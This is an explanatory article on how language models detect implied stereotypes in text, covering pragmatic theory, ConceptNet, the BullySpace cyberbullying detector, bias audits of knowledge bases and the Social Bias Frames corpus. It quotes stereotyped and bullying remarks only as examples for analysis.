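# Common-sense knowledge and implied bias in text: why language models need it and how it is supplied

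## What a reader must already know to see an implied stereotype

Implicit bias in text is a prejudiced or stereotyped meaning that a text conveys without stating it. *Social Bias Frames*, by Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The sentence neither insults nor describes women, but most listeners will take it to imply that women are less qualified. That claim about a group, written as a plain sentence, is the text's implied statement.

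Readers work out what a sentence implies by adding knowledge that the writer takes for granted. Much of it is common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts and expectations that nearly everyone in a community holds and rarely states. Language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to process and produce it) need the same knowledge to flag sentences that imply a stereotype for a moderator, or to explain to a writer what a draft implies. Researchers have tried to supply it for more than a decade, at first with facts entered by hand and more recently with text written by another model.

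### From the hiring sentence to the stereotype

Sap and colleagues give the sentence and the implied statement but leave the reader to work out the reasoning that connects them. One plausible line of reasoning has six steps, and each needs a premise that the sentence doesn't state.

1. People seldom warn against something that nobody would do. So the speaker thinks that someone might lower the standards in order to hire more women.
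2. A hiring standard is a minimum. Lowering it lets in people who would otherwise fail.
3. If plenty of women already met the standard, the employer could hire them and leave it alone. So the speaker thinks that too few women meet it.
4. Nobody is talking about lower standards for men. So the speaker thinks that women fall short more often than men do.
5. The standard measures ability to do the job. (Without this premise, the trouble might lie with the standard, as with a strength test for a desk job.)
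6. What holds for these candidates holds for women in general. Sap and colleagues mark this jump with a pair of brackets, writing "women (candidates) are less qualified".

Step 3 looks like the weakest. An employer with two hundred applications from men and ten from women will hire few women even if the ten are excellent, and the remedy is to advertise more widely. A listener who thinks of this has a reason to stop there. Most don't stop, probably because the belief that women are less able at certain jobs is so familiar that it is an easy conclusion to reach.

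The premises and the conclusion are the speaker's. A listener who is certain that women are as qualified as men can follow all six steps and correctly identify what the speaker conveyed while rejecting the conclusion.

In general, let U be the utterance, K the background knowledge a reader must add to it, and I the implied statement. U supports I only when combined with K. This definition is too easy to satisfy. If K already contains I, the utterance contributes nothing. K can also always be the single premise "if U, then I", which would make any sentence imply anything. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, discuss this second problem as a well-known objection to reconstructing arguments by logic alone. They address it by having annotators name a recognised pattern of reasoning, such as "action A is wrong, X did A, so X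 deserves condemnation", and fill in only what that pattern requires. A reconstruction of the hiring sentence should be similarly restricted to premises that readers hold for reasons unconnected with the sentence.

### Implicature, presupposition, common ground and enthymeme

Philosophers and linguists have several terms for what goes unsaid. One is conversational implicature, which Grice (1975) introduced in *Logic and Conversation*. On his definition, a speaker who says p implicates q when three conditions hold: hearers may presume that the speaker is cooperating, the speaker must think q for the remark to fit that presumption, and the speaker expects hearers to be able to work this out. Cooperating means giving as much information as the conversation needs, saying only what one believes and has evidence for, staying relevant and being clear. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he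 is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so that is what he implicates. In the hiring sentence, step 1 depends on the presumption that the speaker is being relevant.

Under Grice's third condition, a writer who had no idea that readers would infer a stereotype did not, strictly speaking, implicate it, though readers may still infer it. The implied statements that annotators write down record what readers take from a text, not what the writer intended, so Sap and colleagues ask about intent separately.

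A presupposition is something a sentence treats as already settled. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) gives the example "Jo's cat yawned", which presupposes that Jo has a cat. The usual test for a presupposition is whether it survives when the sentence is negated ("Jo's cat didn't yawn") or turned into a question ("Did Jo's cat yawn?"), as this one does. A sentence can take a stereotype for granted in the same way. In Grice's example "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave", the word "therefore" conveys the assumption that bravery follows from being English. Grice calls this a conventional implicature, meaning an implicature fixed by the meaning of a word, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry treats such cases as presuppositions in the ordinary sense of the term.

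Common ground is the information that the people in a conversation treat as shared. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, models it on common belief, in which everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. People can have the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Betty tells Fred and Barney in separate emails that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men know it, but it would be common ground between them only if she had written to them jointly.

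Common ground also grows when a speaker takes something for granted and the listener accepts it. When Alice says that she has to pick up her sister at the airport, Bob learns that she has a sister and doesn't question it. Linguists call this accommodation. The hiring sentence invites the same response, since the speaker treats it as settled that hiring more women requires lower standards, and a colleague who nods along has accepted that premise. Some evidence suggests that people accept claims more readily when they are implied. Pastor and Oostdijk describe an analysis of Italian campaign slogans by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues, in which voters mostly did not challenge contestable claims that the slogans only implied. The same claims met immediate resistance in pilot versions that stated them outright.

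An enthymeme is an argument with a premise or conclusion missing. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) give the example of going from "the weather report predicts rain" to "you should take an umbrella", which depends on the unstated rule that one should take an umbrella when the report predicts rain. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and it suits the hiring sentence well because it lets us work out what the sentence implies by looking for the specific premises or conclusion it leaves out. Computational work on enthymemes mostly had programs recognise a missing premise or choose between candidates, until *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models* (2021) set the harder task of writing one.

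### Denial and disagreement

A speaker can withdraw a conversational implicature without contradiction. "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo left some, but the speaker can add, "In fact, Jo ate all of it." A speaker who says "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" can likewise withdraw the implied stereotype by adding "and we won't need to, because half of our best applicants are women," which removes the premise at step 3. The implication in the sentence about the Englishman can't be withdrawn this way, because adding "but being English has nothing to do with bravery" makes the sentence incoherent.

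This affects how much a listener concedes by agreeing. *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (2023), a paper on answering hate speech, takes up an argument by Perez Gomez that accepting a subtly prejudiced statement as true means accepting the stereotype beneath it. That seems right for the Englishman example but too strong for the hiring sentence, because, as Grice points out, what someone says may be true while what they imply is false. A listener can agree that the standards should stay where they are and still think that women meet them.

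Deniability also helps people who do mean the stereotype. A speaker who implies something false misleads the audience without lying, and can truthfully answer a complaint with "I never said that". However, only the speaker or the setting can cancel the implication, and a denial made only after a complaint may not persuade anyone.

Readers with different knowledge infer different meanings from a remark because the inference depends on every premise. Grice requires that the background knowledge be available to both parties and that both know or assume it is. A reader who lacks a premise cannot complete the inference, so the remark seems innocent or pointless. A reader with different knowledge may infer something else. In Grice's opening example, a man says of a friend with a new job at a bank that "he hasn't been to prison yet". This might mean that the friend is easily tempted or that his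 colleagues are treacherous. The list of possible explanations may have no end, and Grice concludes that an implicature can be indeterminate to the same extent.

Pastor and Oostdijk had at least three people judge whether each of 1,482 tweets about immigration and COVID-19 contained an enthymeme. Agreement was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Some of the disagreement is error on a tiring task, but at least part of it seems to reflect real differences in how people read. In preliminary experiments, models trained on the spread of answers could outperform models trained only on the majority's answer, and they gained most on the tweets that annotators found hardest to agree on.

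### Five kinds of missing knowledge

"Background knowledge" covers several kinds of thing, and a source that holds one kind may hold nothing of another.

| Kind | Text | What the reader must add |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | "I have to work", in answer to a party invitation | Going to the party is not work |
| Events and named entities | A post that mentions Charlottesville and explains nothing | White nationalists rallied in that Virginia city in 2017 |
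| Stereotype knowledge | "Women cry" | Some people believe that women are emotional and therefore weak |
| The situation | "Let someone younger set up the projector" | Whether a woman of seventy is joking about herself or her manager is talking about her |
| Insiders' codes | A remark between two adults, worded so that a child in the room will miss it | What the adults understand by those words |

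The last example is adapted from Grice, who uses it to show that a speaker can be obscure on purpose and still cooperate with the intended hearer. Political dog whistles, phrases with a second meaning for a chosen audience, work much the same way.

*Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (Herdağdelen and Baroni, 2011) describes common-sense knowledge as simple facts that nearly everyone knows but almost never states, such as that rivers flow downhill. These facts are therefore hard to collect, and anyone who learns only from text will see them less often than their importance warrants.

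Stereotype knowledge needs more care, because a reader must know that a belief about a group is in circulation without taking it to be true. Herdağdelen and Baroni argue that a program that deals with people should know that women are expected to like shopping and men to like football. They add that if nobody marks such beliefs as stereotypes, they end up hidden among ordinary facts. To measure how much of this knowledge can be drawn from text, they asked people to rate 441 everyday actions from −2 (typically feminine) to 2 (typically masculine). "Become nurse" was rated −2 and "catch football" 2. They then predicted the ratings from who mentioned each action on Twitter and from the names and pronouns around it on web pages. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.47, so text on the web evidently carries a fair amount of stereotype knowledge, with plenty of noise.

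### Three meanings of "implicit bias"

The phrase "implicit bias" has two other, more common uses. In psychology, it refers to people's unconscious attitudes. Researchers usually measure these with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly someone pairs a group with good or bad words. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) cites research suggesting that the test may also pick up conscious attitudes. In work on language models, the phrase usually refers to a model's own skewed behaviour. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes a model that rejects the claim that men are better leaders but then favours male candidates for a leadership post.

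Implicit bias in text is a property of what someone wrote. Lin and Li illustrate it with two sentences: "Women are weak" is explicit, while "women cry" only hints at weakness and leaves the reader to interpret it. Their survey of implicit bias presents this pair while discussing stories that models generate, so it doesn't clearly separate bias in a text from bias in a model. A model with skewed hiring preferences may still be good at spotting a stereotype in someone else's post. Implicit bias in a text also differs from unconscious bias in its writer, who may have chosen deniable wording on purpose.

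### Knowledge graphs and triples

The best-known store of everyday facts in this field is ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that holds each fact as a triple in the form "thing, relation, thing". In *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016), "a dog has a tail" is (dog, HasA, tail), and "a car is used for driving" is (car, UsedFor, driving). That version has 36 core relations and over 21 million links between words and phrases in many languages. The total is a poor guide to how much common sense ConceptNet holds, since 18.1 million of the links come from Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary. Much of what people value in ConceptNet comes from smaller sources, above all Open Mind Common Sense, a project that gathered everyday facts from volunteers.

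Of the five kinds of knowledge, ConceptNet mainly covers the first. Speer and colleagues focused on the common-sense meanings of words and left named entities to other resources, such as DBPedia, which draws on Wikipedia. Stereotype knowledge fits badly into triples. A dictionary can explain that a word is a slur and warn against using it, but in a graph the same entry becomes only a link between two words. When ConceptNet 5.8 came out in 2020, its maintainer described filtering out many offensive associations for this reason and reported no significant change on the project's semantic benchmarks. The benchmarks in the 2016 paper test tasks such as word similarity and analogies, so a result like this is little evidence of whether the deleted links would have helped a program recognise an insult.

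The format itself also limits what can be recorded. A triple joins two terms by one relation, so it can't express a conditional like step 3 of the hiring derivation: if enough women met the standard, nobody would need to lower it.

### How researchers score the results

When a model only has to decide whether a text conveys a stereotype, the usual score is F1. Suppose that 40 of 100 posts convey one, and that a program flags 50 posts and is right about 30 of them. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that deserve the flag, is 30/50 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of deserving posts that it finds, is 30/40 = 0.75. F1 combines the two:

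F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The program's F1 for the harmless posts is about 0.73, which gives a macro F1 of about 0.70. Macro F1 is useful when one class is rare, because a program can't score well by ignoring that class.

Scoring a model that writes out the implied statement is much harder. Researchers mostly rely on overlap scores, which compare the model's sentence with one that a person wrote. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap and colleagues used BLEU-2, ROUGE-L and a distance between word vectors. BLEU-2 measures how many of the model's single words and adjacent word pairs also occur in the person's sentence. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that the two sentences share in the same order, gaps allowed. If the person's sentence is "women are less qualified", two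 possible outputs score as follows on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model's sentence | Correct? | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| female applicants fall short of the bar | yes | 0 | 0 |
| women are more qualified | no | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The correct answer scores zero, while the reversed one scores fairly well. Comparing the output with sentences written by several people, as Sap and colleagues did, reduces the problem. BERTScore, which compares words by the vectors that a language model assigns to them, gives some credit for "female applicants". But words like "more" and "less" appear in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors, so it can still miss a reversal. People also differ in how they word the same premise. In a study by Boltužić and Šnajder, cited by Pastor and Oostdijk, annotators supplied the premises linking 500 pairs of claims from online debates, and their wordings overlapped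 by only 32%. Small differences in these scores therefore mean little unless someone has also read the sentences.

### Four ways to supply the knowledge

Knowledge infusion means giving a model background knowledge, either by training the model on it or by adding it to the input. There are four main ways to do it.

1. Train the model on written-out implications. People read posts and write down what each one implies, as annotators did for SBIC, the corpus that accompanies *Social Bias Frames*, and the model learns to do the same. It picks up whatever knowledge the annotators happened to use, without ever seeing the premises.
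2. Train the model on a store of facts, for example ConceptNet triples turned into sentences, before it learns the task itself.
3. Add retrieved facts to the input. A program looks up the words or names in a post and places what it finds beside the post. For names this takes entity linking, which means matching a name to its entry in a reference source such as Wikipedia.
4. Add text written by a model. A language model writes an explanation or some background for the post, and the same model or another one reads the two together.

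The first two methods change the model, so they can only cover what people knew when they assembled the training data. A post about last week's news needs one of the other two, and only retrieval can supply information about an event missing from the writing model's training data. But retrieval by word lookup returns general facts about the word, and most of them will have nothing to do with the post.

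Text from a model can be much more specific, and it can contain the conditionals that triples leave out. In a recent example from outside the study of bias, Feng and Hunter gave DeepSeek v3.2, a large language model, a premise, a claim and a label for whether the claim follows from the premise or contradicts it, and asked for either one or six linking premises. A parser then turned all the sentences into logical formulas, and a solver tested whether the claim follows by checking whether the premises were inconsistent with its negation. This check guards against linking premises that sound good but don't connect the original premise to the claim. However, it relies on a second language model to judge which phrases mean nearly the same thing. DeepSeek was also given the correct label before it wrote the linking premises, whereas a program that has to decide whether a new post conveys a stereotype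 has no such label.

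## BullySpace: stereotypes written down as facts for a program

BullySpace was an early attempt to give a program knowledge of stereotypes. A group at the MIT Media Lab built it to find bullying that contains no rude words. Lieberman, Dinakar and Jones, three of its developers, give the example of telling a boy "You'd look great in lipstick and a dress." Each word is harmless or kind on its own. To see the insult, a reader must know that people associate lipstick and dresses with women, and that many boys would take the comparison as an attack.

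In *Common Sense Reasoning for Detection, Prevention, and Mitigation of Cyberbullying*, Dinakar, Jones and colleagues (2012) first tried ordinary classifiers, which learn from labelled examples what words tend to appear in abusive comments. These correctly labelled between 63% and 80% of unseen YouTube comments, depending on the method and topic. They detected slurs and swearing but missed remarks with no abusive words, such as "she will be good at pressing my shirt", so the group decided to write down the knowledge the classifiers lacked.

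### Joining 200 assertions to ConceptNet

The developers read bullying posts from Formspring, a social network popular with teenagers, and listed the stereotypes about gender and sexuality that the posts relied on. They produced more than 200 assertions in ConceptNet's format, including "makeup is used by girls", "a toupee is used by men" and "lipstick is part of makeup".

A list this short misses a lot. If it mentioned only lipstick and makeup, it would miss a taunt about mascara. So the developers used a technique called AnalogySpace to merge the list with ConceptNet 4, an early version of the graph.

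AnalogySpace turns a graph into a large table of numbers. Each row is a concept, such as "blouse", and each column is a feature, such as "is worn by girls". A cell is positive if the graph contains a statement that the concept has the feature, negative if it contains a statement that the concept lacks it, and 0 if it contains neither. To measure how similar two concepts are, the program multiplies their rows column by column and adds up the results (the dot product).

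The developers made one table from ConceptNet and another from their own assertions, and gave the second double weight in the merger so that ConceptNet wouldn't swamp it. They then compressed the merged table A with a standard method called singular value decomposition:

A ≈ UₖΣₖVₖᵀ, with k = 100

This keeps the 100 strongest patterns in the table and discards the rest, which has the useful side effect of filling gaps. Here is the same calculation, keeping only the strongest pattern, on an invented table with two concepts and two features.

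| | Part of makeup | Used by girls |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick, before | 1 | 1 |
| Mascara, before | 1 | 0 |
| Lipstick, after | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Mascara, after | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Nobody entered anything about who uses mascara. But mascara resembles lipstick, so its 0 becomes 0.45.

### One comment from words to verdict

Dinakar and colleagues work through the comment "Hey Brandon, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you visit?" BullySpace handles it as follows.

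1. The program strips punctuation and drops very common words such as "you" and "did".
2. It looks for concepts that have a row in the merged table. The important ones here are "gorgeous" and "beauty salon".
3. It measures how similar each of them is to four reference concepts: good, bad, girl and boy.
4. It rescales the results into overall scores for the comment, which comes out far closer to "girl" than to "boy". "Gorgeous" also has a positive connotation, so a program that looked only for hostile words would take the comment for a compliment.
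5. If the comment went to a boy, it becomes a candidate for bullying and deserves a closer look.

The last step requires knowing that Brandon is a boy and that boys in this setting dislike being compared with girls, and the scores contain neither piece of knowledge. Dinakar and colleagues point out that a similar remark may be innocent in a conversation between openly gay people, but the program can't tell the two settings apart.

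It's also unclear how high a score has to be to count. "Did you go shopping yesterday?" leans towards "girl" and "good" as well, though the developers call it fairly innocent. Sent to a boy, it would meet the same condition as the beauty salon comment, and the developers give no cut-off to separate the two.

BullySpace never produces an implied statement. A moderator sees that a comment scores high for "girl" and has to work out the insult unaided.

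### Fifty posts and three judges

For the test, three annotators, one of whom worked with middle-school children, searched the Formspring data for posts that contained no profanity but implicitly attacked someone's sexuality or speculated about it. They found 61, of which 50 became the test set. BullySpace scored each post against "girl" and "boy", and the same annotators then judged whether the scores made sense. They agreed with the program on 35, 38 and 34 of the 50 posts (Dinakar, Picard and Lieberman, 2015, an extended abstract of the same title), an average of 71%.

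This isn't a detection rate, because Formspring's users or moderators had already flagged every post as bullying and the program had no harmless comments to flag by mistake. The judges also saw the program's scores before giving their opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree. In 2012, Dinakar and colleagues concluded that their methods together could identify potential bullying with an accuracy approaching 80%, but this test can't establish that accuracy for BullySpace.

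The test also doesn't show how much the hand-written stereotypes helped. The stereotypes came from the same Formspring data as the 50 test posts, and the developers don't mention setting those posts aside while writing them. They also don't report a run with ConceptNet alone.

BullySpace misclassified the post "George Michael or Elton John?", giving it a very high score for "boy" because both singers are men. All three judges saw that the writer was hinting at the target's sexuality, since both singers are openly gay. To detect this, BullySpace would have needed facts about named people and a reference concept other than "girl" and "boy". The program correctly scored "why did you stop wearing makeup?" higher for "girl" (60.7%) than for "boy" (32.2%), but the judges disagreed with the proportions. Dinakar and colleagues blame ConceptNet's scoring, which depends on how often people have entered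 an assertion.

Errors like these matter less if the scores only decide which complaints a moderator reads first, which is how the developers meant to use them. Coverage is a bigger problem. The developers suggest that the method could handle insults about appearance by adding "fat" as a reference concept, with cheeseburgers closer to it than salads are. But people would have to write and update reference concepts and a list of stereotypes for each new topic.

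### Sexist tweets with facts attached

Sharifirad, Jafarpour and Matwin (2018) used existing knowledge bases instead of a hand-written list. They trained classifiers to sort about 800 sexist tweets by type of harassment, and expanded each tweet with related terms from ConceptNet and descriptions from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited store of facts. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, report that this raised accuracy by about five points. The gain ranged from 1 point for a support vector machine to 19 for a recurrent neural network.

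The knowledge probably doesn't account for all of this. In one published example, the word "down" in a tweet brought in "soft feather from goose". Without a comparison in which the tweets received unrelated words, nobody can tell whether relevant facts made the difference.

The same researchers also created new tweets by swapping words for their neighbours in ConceptNet, and the best accuracy rose from 75% to 98%. I would not rely much on that figure, because one class grew from 6 tweets to about 1,000, and near-copies of the same tweet probably ended up in both the training and the test data.

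More recently, Brook and Markov found a much smaller gain when they added ConceptNet's word vectors to tweets from a large collection labelled for implicit hate speech. Macro F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.74.

### The same form for a stereotype and a fact

A program can't recognise a stereotype unless it contains that stereotype in some form. BullySpace contains both "lipstick is part of makeup", a fact about what lipstick is, and "makeup is used by girls", an expectation about who wears it. The graph stores both as ordinary triples, with nothing to distinguish the fact from the expectation.

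ConceptNet already had the same problem. Its volunteers had entered that girls are capable of doing housework and holding puppies, and that boys are capable of wrestling and shouting loudly. Each statement is true, and they form a stereotype only because people thought of housework when they described girls and wrestling when they described boys. No one could find the stereotype by checking the statements one at a time.

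Dinakar and colleagues treat common-sense knowledge as a guide to what the average person thinks, and they stress that they don't endorse the stereotypes. Reading the graph this way is reasonable when the task is to spot an insult. But other developers use ConceptNet in programs that answer questions or write stories, where a triple is treated as a fact about the world. Herdağdelen and Baroni quote an early warning about this from Sherron (2000), who was writing about Cyc, another large store of common sense. Sherron feared that Cyc would draw inferences from stereotypes about women and so reinforce them among its users.

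### An audit of ConceptNet and GenericsKB

Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how much prejudice such stores contain by auditing ConceptNet 5.7 and GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken from websites. The title of their paper, *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, refers to a ConceptNet triple that links "lawyer" to "dishonest". Another triple links grandmothers to forwarding annoying prayer emails.

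Mehrabi and colleagues gathered the statements about 329 target words for nationalities and origins, genders, religions and professions, and turned ConceptNet's triples into sentences. Two programs then labelled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. One measured sentiment, the general tone of the wording, and the other measured regard, how favourably a sentence portrays the people it describes. The researchers hid the name of the group from both programs so that any bias the programs had about that group wouldn't affect the labels.

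They defined two measures. Overgeneralisation is the share of statements about a group that are negative, with a matching score for positive ones:

O⁻(group) = 100 × negative statements about the group / all statements about the group

If a store had 40 statements about lawyers and 6 were negative, O⁻ would be 15%. Praise counts too, because "British people are brilliant" is as much a generalisation as an insult is.

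Disparity is the variance of a quantity across groups, that is, the average squared distance from the mean. Mehrabi and colleagues calculated it for the number of statements about each group and for the overgeneralisation scores.

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Statements audited | over 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| Positive or negative by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Positive or negative by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
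| Sentiment labels that matched people's | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| Regard labels that matched people's | 75.4% | 60.9% |

Groups differed widely around these averages. The share of statements rated negative by the regard measure reached 17% for one target word in ConceptNet and 100% for one in GenericsKB. The standard deviation of this share was about 3 percentage points in ConceptNet and 15 in GenericsKB (variances of 8.74 and 238). Some targets had thousands of statements and others almost none.

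The percentages in the table are rough estimates of bias. Human raters labelled a sample of ConceptNet statements and saw prejudice in only 34% of those that the regard program marked as negative. The sentiment program was right more often when it marked a statement as negative, but it found only 26% of the prejudiced statements. The raters agreed with one another only moderately.

Some of the false alarms are easy to explain. The paper's appendix shows "accident and emergency" among the negative associations of "British". British hospitals use the phrase for their emergency department, and it probably got on the list because a dictionary marks it as British usage. The appendix also shows "cervical cancer" among the negative associations of "female", but the link is medical, since the cervix is part of the female reproductive system.

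The audit must also miss many stereotypes, because it checks for praise and blame. "Lipstick is used by girls" contains neither, so the audit would probably classify it as neutral, along with many of the other assertions that BullySpace needed.

### What models trained on ConceptNet produced

Mehrabi and colleagues then examined COMeT, a language model that other researchers had trained on ConceptNet to write new triples. They gave it the same target words and collected about 112,000 statements. Roughly 37% were positive or negative by sentiment and 22% by regard, compared with about 5% and 4% in ConceptNet, calculated the same way. In one mild example, COMeT gave economists the property "sexist".

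They also tested a story generator trained on examples from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, a store of everyday causes and effects. In its stories about religious groups, the share of negative sentences ranged from 0% to 60%.

Both models produce prejudiced statements, but the comparison can't show how many of these come from ConceptNet or whether the models amplified its prejudices. COMeT began as GPT and the story generator as GPT-2, which had both already learned from large amounts of text, and Mehrabi and colleagues didn't test either model without the added facts. COMeT also had to complete every relation for every group, including "causes" and "desires", which are more likely to draw out judgements than a dictionary link is. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), a survey of the wider literature, concludes that knowledge graphs contain social biases and pass them on to the systems that use them.

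As a remedy, Mehrabi and colleagues removed every triple that either program had labelled positive or negative, and trained COMeT again on the rest.

| | Original COMeT | Filtered COMeT |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Valid common sense according to people | 55.8% | 49.9% |

The automatic measures barely changed. People judged more of the output neutral but less of it valid. For professions, the share of neutral statements rose from 57.0% to 62.2% with no loss of quality, while for national and other origins, the share of valid statements fell from 41.0% to 30.1%.

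Filtering may still be worthwhile for a story generator, but it is the wrong remedy for a program that has to recognise implied stereotypes, because it deletes the knowledge the program needs.

### Marking a triple as "believed by some"

The alternative is to keep the stereotype but label it as a belief. The ratings Herdağdelen and Baroni collected are an early example. A high masculine rating for "catch football" describes the raters' expectations, so it stays true however many women play.

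A plain triple has no room for this. The store would need a statement about a statement, such as:

(some people, believe, (women, are, less qualified))

Any program that uses the store would also need a rule that the inner triple doesn't follow from the outer one. ConceptNet 4 had two extra fields, but neither was enough to represent a stereotype as a belief. One scored whether people in general thought an assertion true, but a popular stereotype can score as high as a fact. The other marked an assertion as affirmed or denied. Marking "women are less qualified" as denied correctly rejects the claim but doesn't record that anyone believes it.

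The mark should also include who holds the belief, where and when, since stereotypes differ between communities and change over time. Herdağdelen and Baroni used 112 raters but didn't record their gender, which would have been useful in a study of gender expectations. On average, a rater had a 44% chance of agreeing with the majority's answer, compared with about 17% for random guessing among six options. So even when a statement is marked "people believe this", often only some people do.

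Someone would then have to decide which triples to mark. This would be easy for BullySpace, because its developers wrote all their assertions as stereotypes and could mark them all. ConceptNet is far too large to check by hand, and the programs in Mehrabi and colleagues' audit made too many mistakes to do the marking automatically. The mark also wouldn't show whether a belief is true. "Lipstick is used by girls" is both a stereotype and a fair generalisation, because most people who wear lipstick are women. The store would need separate fields for who believes something and what the evidence shows.

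Finally, the mark has to survive whatever a program does with the data. AnalogySpace would lose it, because once the table has been compressed, mascara's 0.45 for "used by girls" carries no record of whether it came from a fact or a stereotype. Keeping the mark is easier with a language model trained on sentences, since it can be part of the sentence, as in "some people believe that women are less qualified". Someone would still have to check that the model doesn't drop "some people believe that" when it writes.

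## Social Bias Frames: training models on implications written by people

BullySpace's developers wrote down background facts that the program used to find insults. In 2020, Sap and colleagues instead started with people's written descriptions of what thousands of real posts implied.

### Seven questions about one post

Sap and colleagues' format, which they call a Social Bias Frame, has seven fields. The last column of the table gives the answers in their data for a post whose writer begins "My problem with Korean artists" and complains about not being able to pronounce their names.

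| Field | What it records | Possible answers | This post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Whether the post could offend anyone | yes, maybe, no | yes |
| Intent | Whether the writer meant to offend | yes, probably, probably not, no | no |
| Lewdness | Whether it contains sexual references | yes, maybe, no | no |
| Group targeted | Whether it concerns a group or only an individual | yes, no | yes |
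| Which group | The group's name | free text, with suggestions | Korean folks |
| Implied statement | The stereotype, in a few words | free text | have weird names |
| In-group speaker | Whether the writer seems to belong to the group | yes, maybe, no | no |

The complaint is offensive even though the writer didn't intend it to be. The writer is admitting a failing of their own, but blaming the names implies that there is something odd about them. The format includes the last field because a Korean singer who made the same complaint would probably be joking. This is the only field about the speaker. COBRA Frames, a later format, adds much more about the speaker and the setting.

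Social Bias Frames asked annotators for characteristics that US society "(usually wrongly) associates with the group", so it was asking for their knowledge of stereotypes, not their own opinions. This wording supplies the "believed by some" mark that ConceptNet lacks. The answers themselves, such as "have weird names", don't include that mark, so anyone who reuses them has to remember what the question was.

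### Where the posts and answers came from

The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains 44,671 English posts. About 36% come from Reddit, mostly from forums for deliberately offensive jokes. Another 37% come from Twitter collections that other researchers had built to study abuse, and 27% come from extremist sites and banned forums. Only 2,011 posts, less than 5%, come from a collection of possible microaggressions, the subtle slights that most resemble the hiring sentence.

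Three people annotated each post through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They wrote two to four stereotypes for every group they thought a post targeted. The resulting 147,139 annotation tuples, each joining a post to one set of answers, cover 1,414 groups.

Two annotators gave the same answer 82.4% of the time on average, and Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.45, but agreement varied a lot between questions. On whether the writer belonged to the targeted group, annotators agreed 94% of the time, but alpha was only 0.17. Alpha was low because they answered yes only 4.6% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would already agree on about 91% of posts.

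The averages also appear to leave out the implied statements, since the figures for the other six fields alone produce the same averages. So they don't measure how often two people found the same stereotype in a post, which is what matters most for this method.

### How the frame becomes a sentence to complete

GPT-2 does one thing, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. To use it, Sap and colleagues wrote each post and its frame as a single sequence. For the post about Korean artists, it runs as follows, with slashes between the parts:

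start marker / the post / separator / not lewd / offensive / not intended / group targeted / separator / Korean folks / separator / have weird names / separator / speaker not in the group / end marker

Each yes-or-no answer is a special token of its own, and "maybe" and "probably" count as yes. During training, the model adjusts itself to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

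Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that after "Korean folks have" the model gives "weird" a probability of 0.1 and "strange" a probability of 0.4. The annotator wrote "weird", which adds −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3 to the sum. "Strange" would have added only 0.9. The loss penalises the model for preferring a good synonym because it compares tokens rather than meanings.

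For a new post, the model receives everything up to the first separator and generates the rest one token at a time. It generates the implied statement after its predictions about offensiveness and the group, so an early mistake can cause errors in everything that follows. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always selects the most probable next token.

### Good at flagging, poor at explaining

The table shows the annotators' agreement alongside GPT-2's results with greedy decoding, on posts the model hadn't seen in training. All scores are out of 100.

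| Field | Annotators' alpha | GPT-2's score |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.51 | F1 78.8 |
| Intent | 0.46 | F1 78.6 |
| Lewdness | 0.62 | F1 80.7 |
| Group targeted | 0.48 | F1 69.9 |
| Which group | 0.50 | BLEU-2 77.0 |
| Implied statement | not reported | BLEU-2 52.2 |
| In-group speaker | 0.17 | never answered yes |

When GPT-2 labelled a post offensive, it was right 90% of the time, but it missed about 30% of the offensive posts. It rarely identified in-group speakers, finding only 14% of them in the development set (the posts used for tuning).

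A BLEU-2 of 52 is hard to interpret, since a sentence with the opposite meaning can score nearly as high, so Sap and colleagues also read a selection of the outputs. The model tended to get the stereotype right when the post shared words with it. For a post that called liberals liars and used an insulting nickname for them, the model correctly gave the implied stereotype as "liberals are stupid". When the post didn't share words with the stereotype, the model often gave a stock stereotype about the group. For a post about the election of Hamas in Gaza, it wrote that Muslims are terrorists, whereas the annotators had mostly written about authoritarian government.

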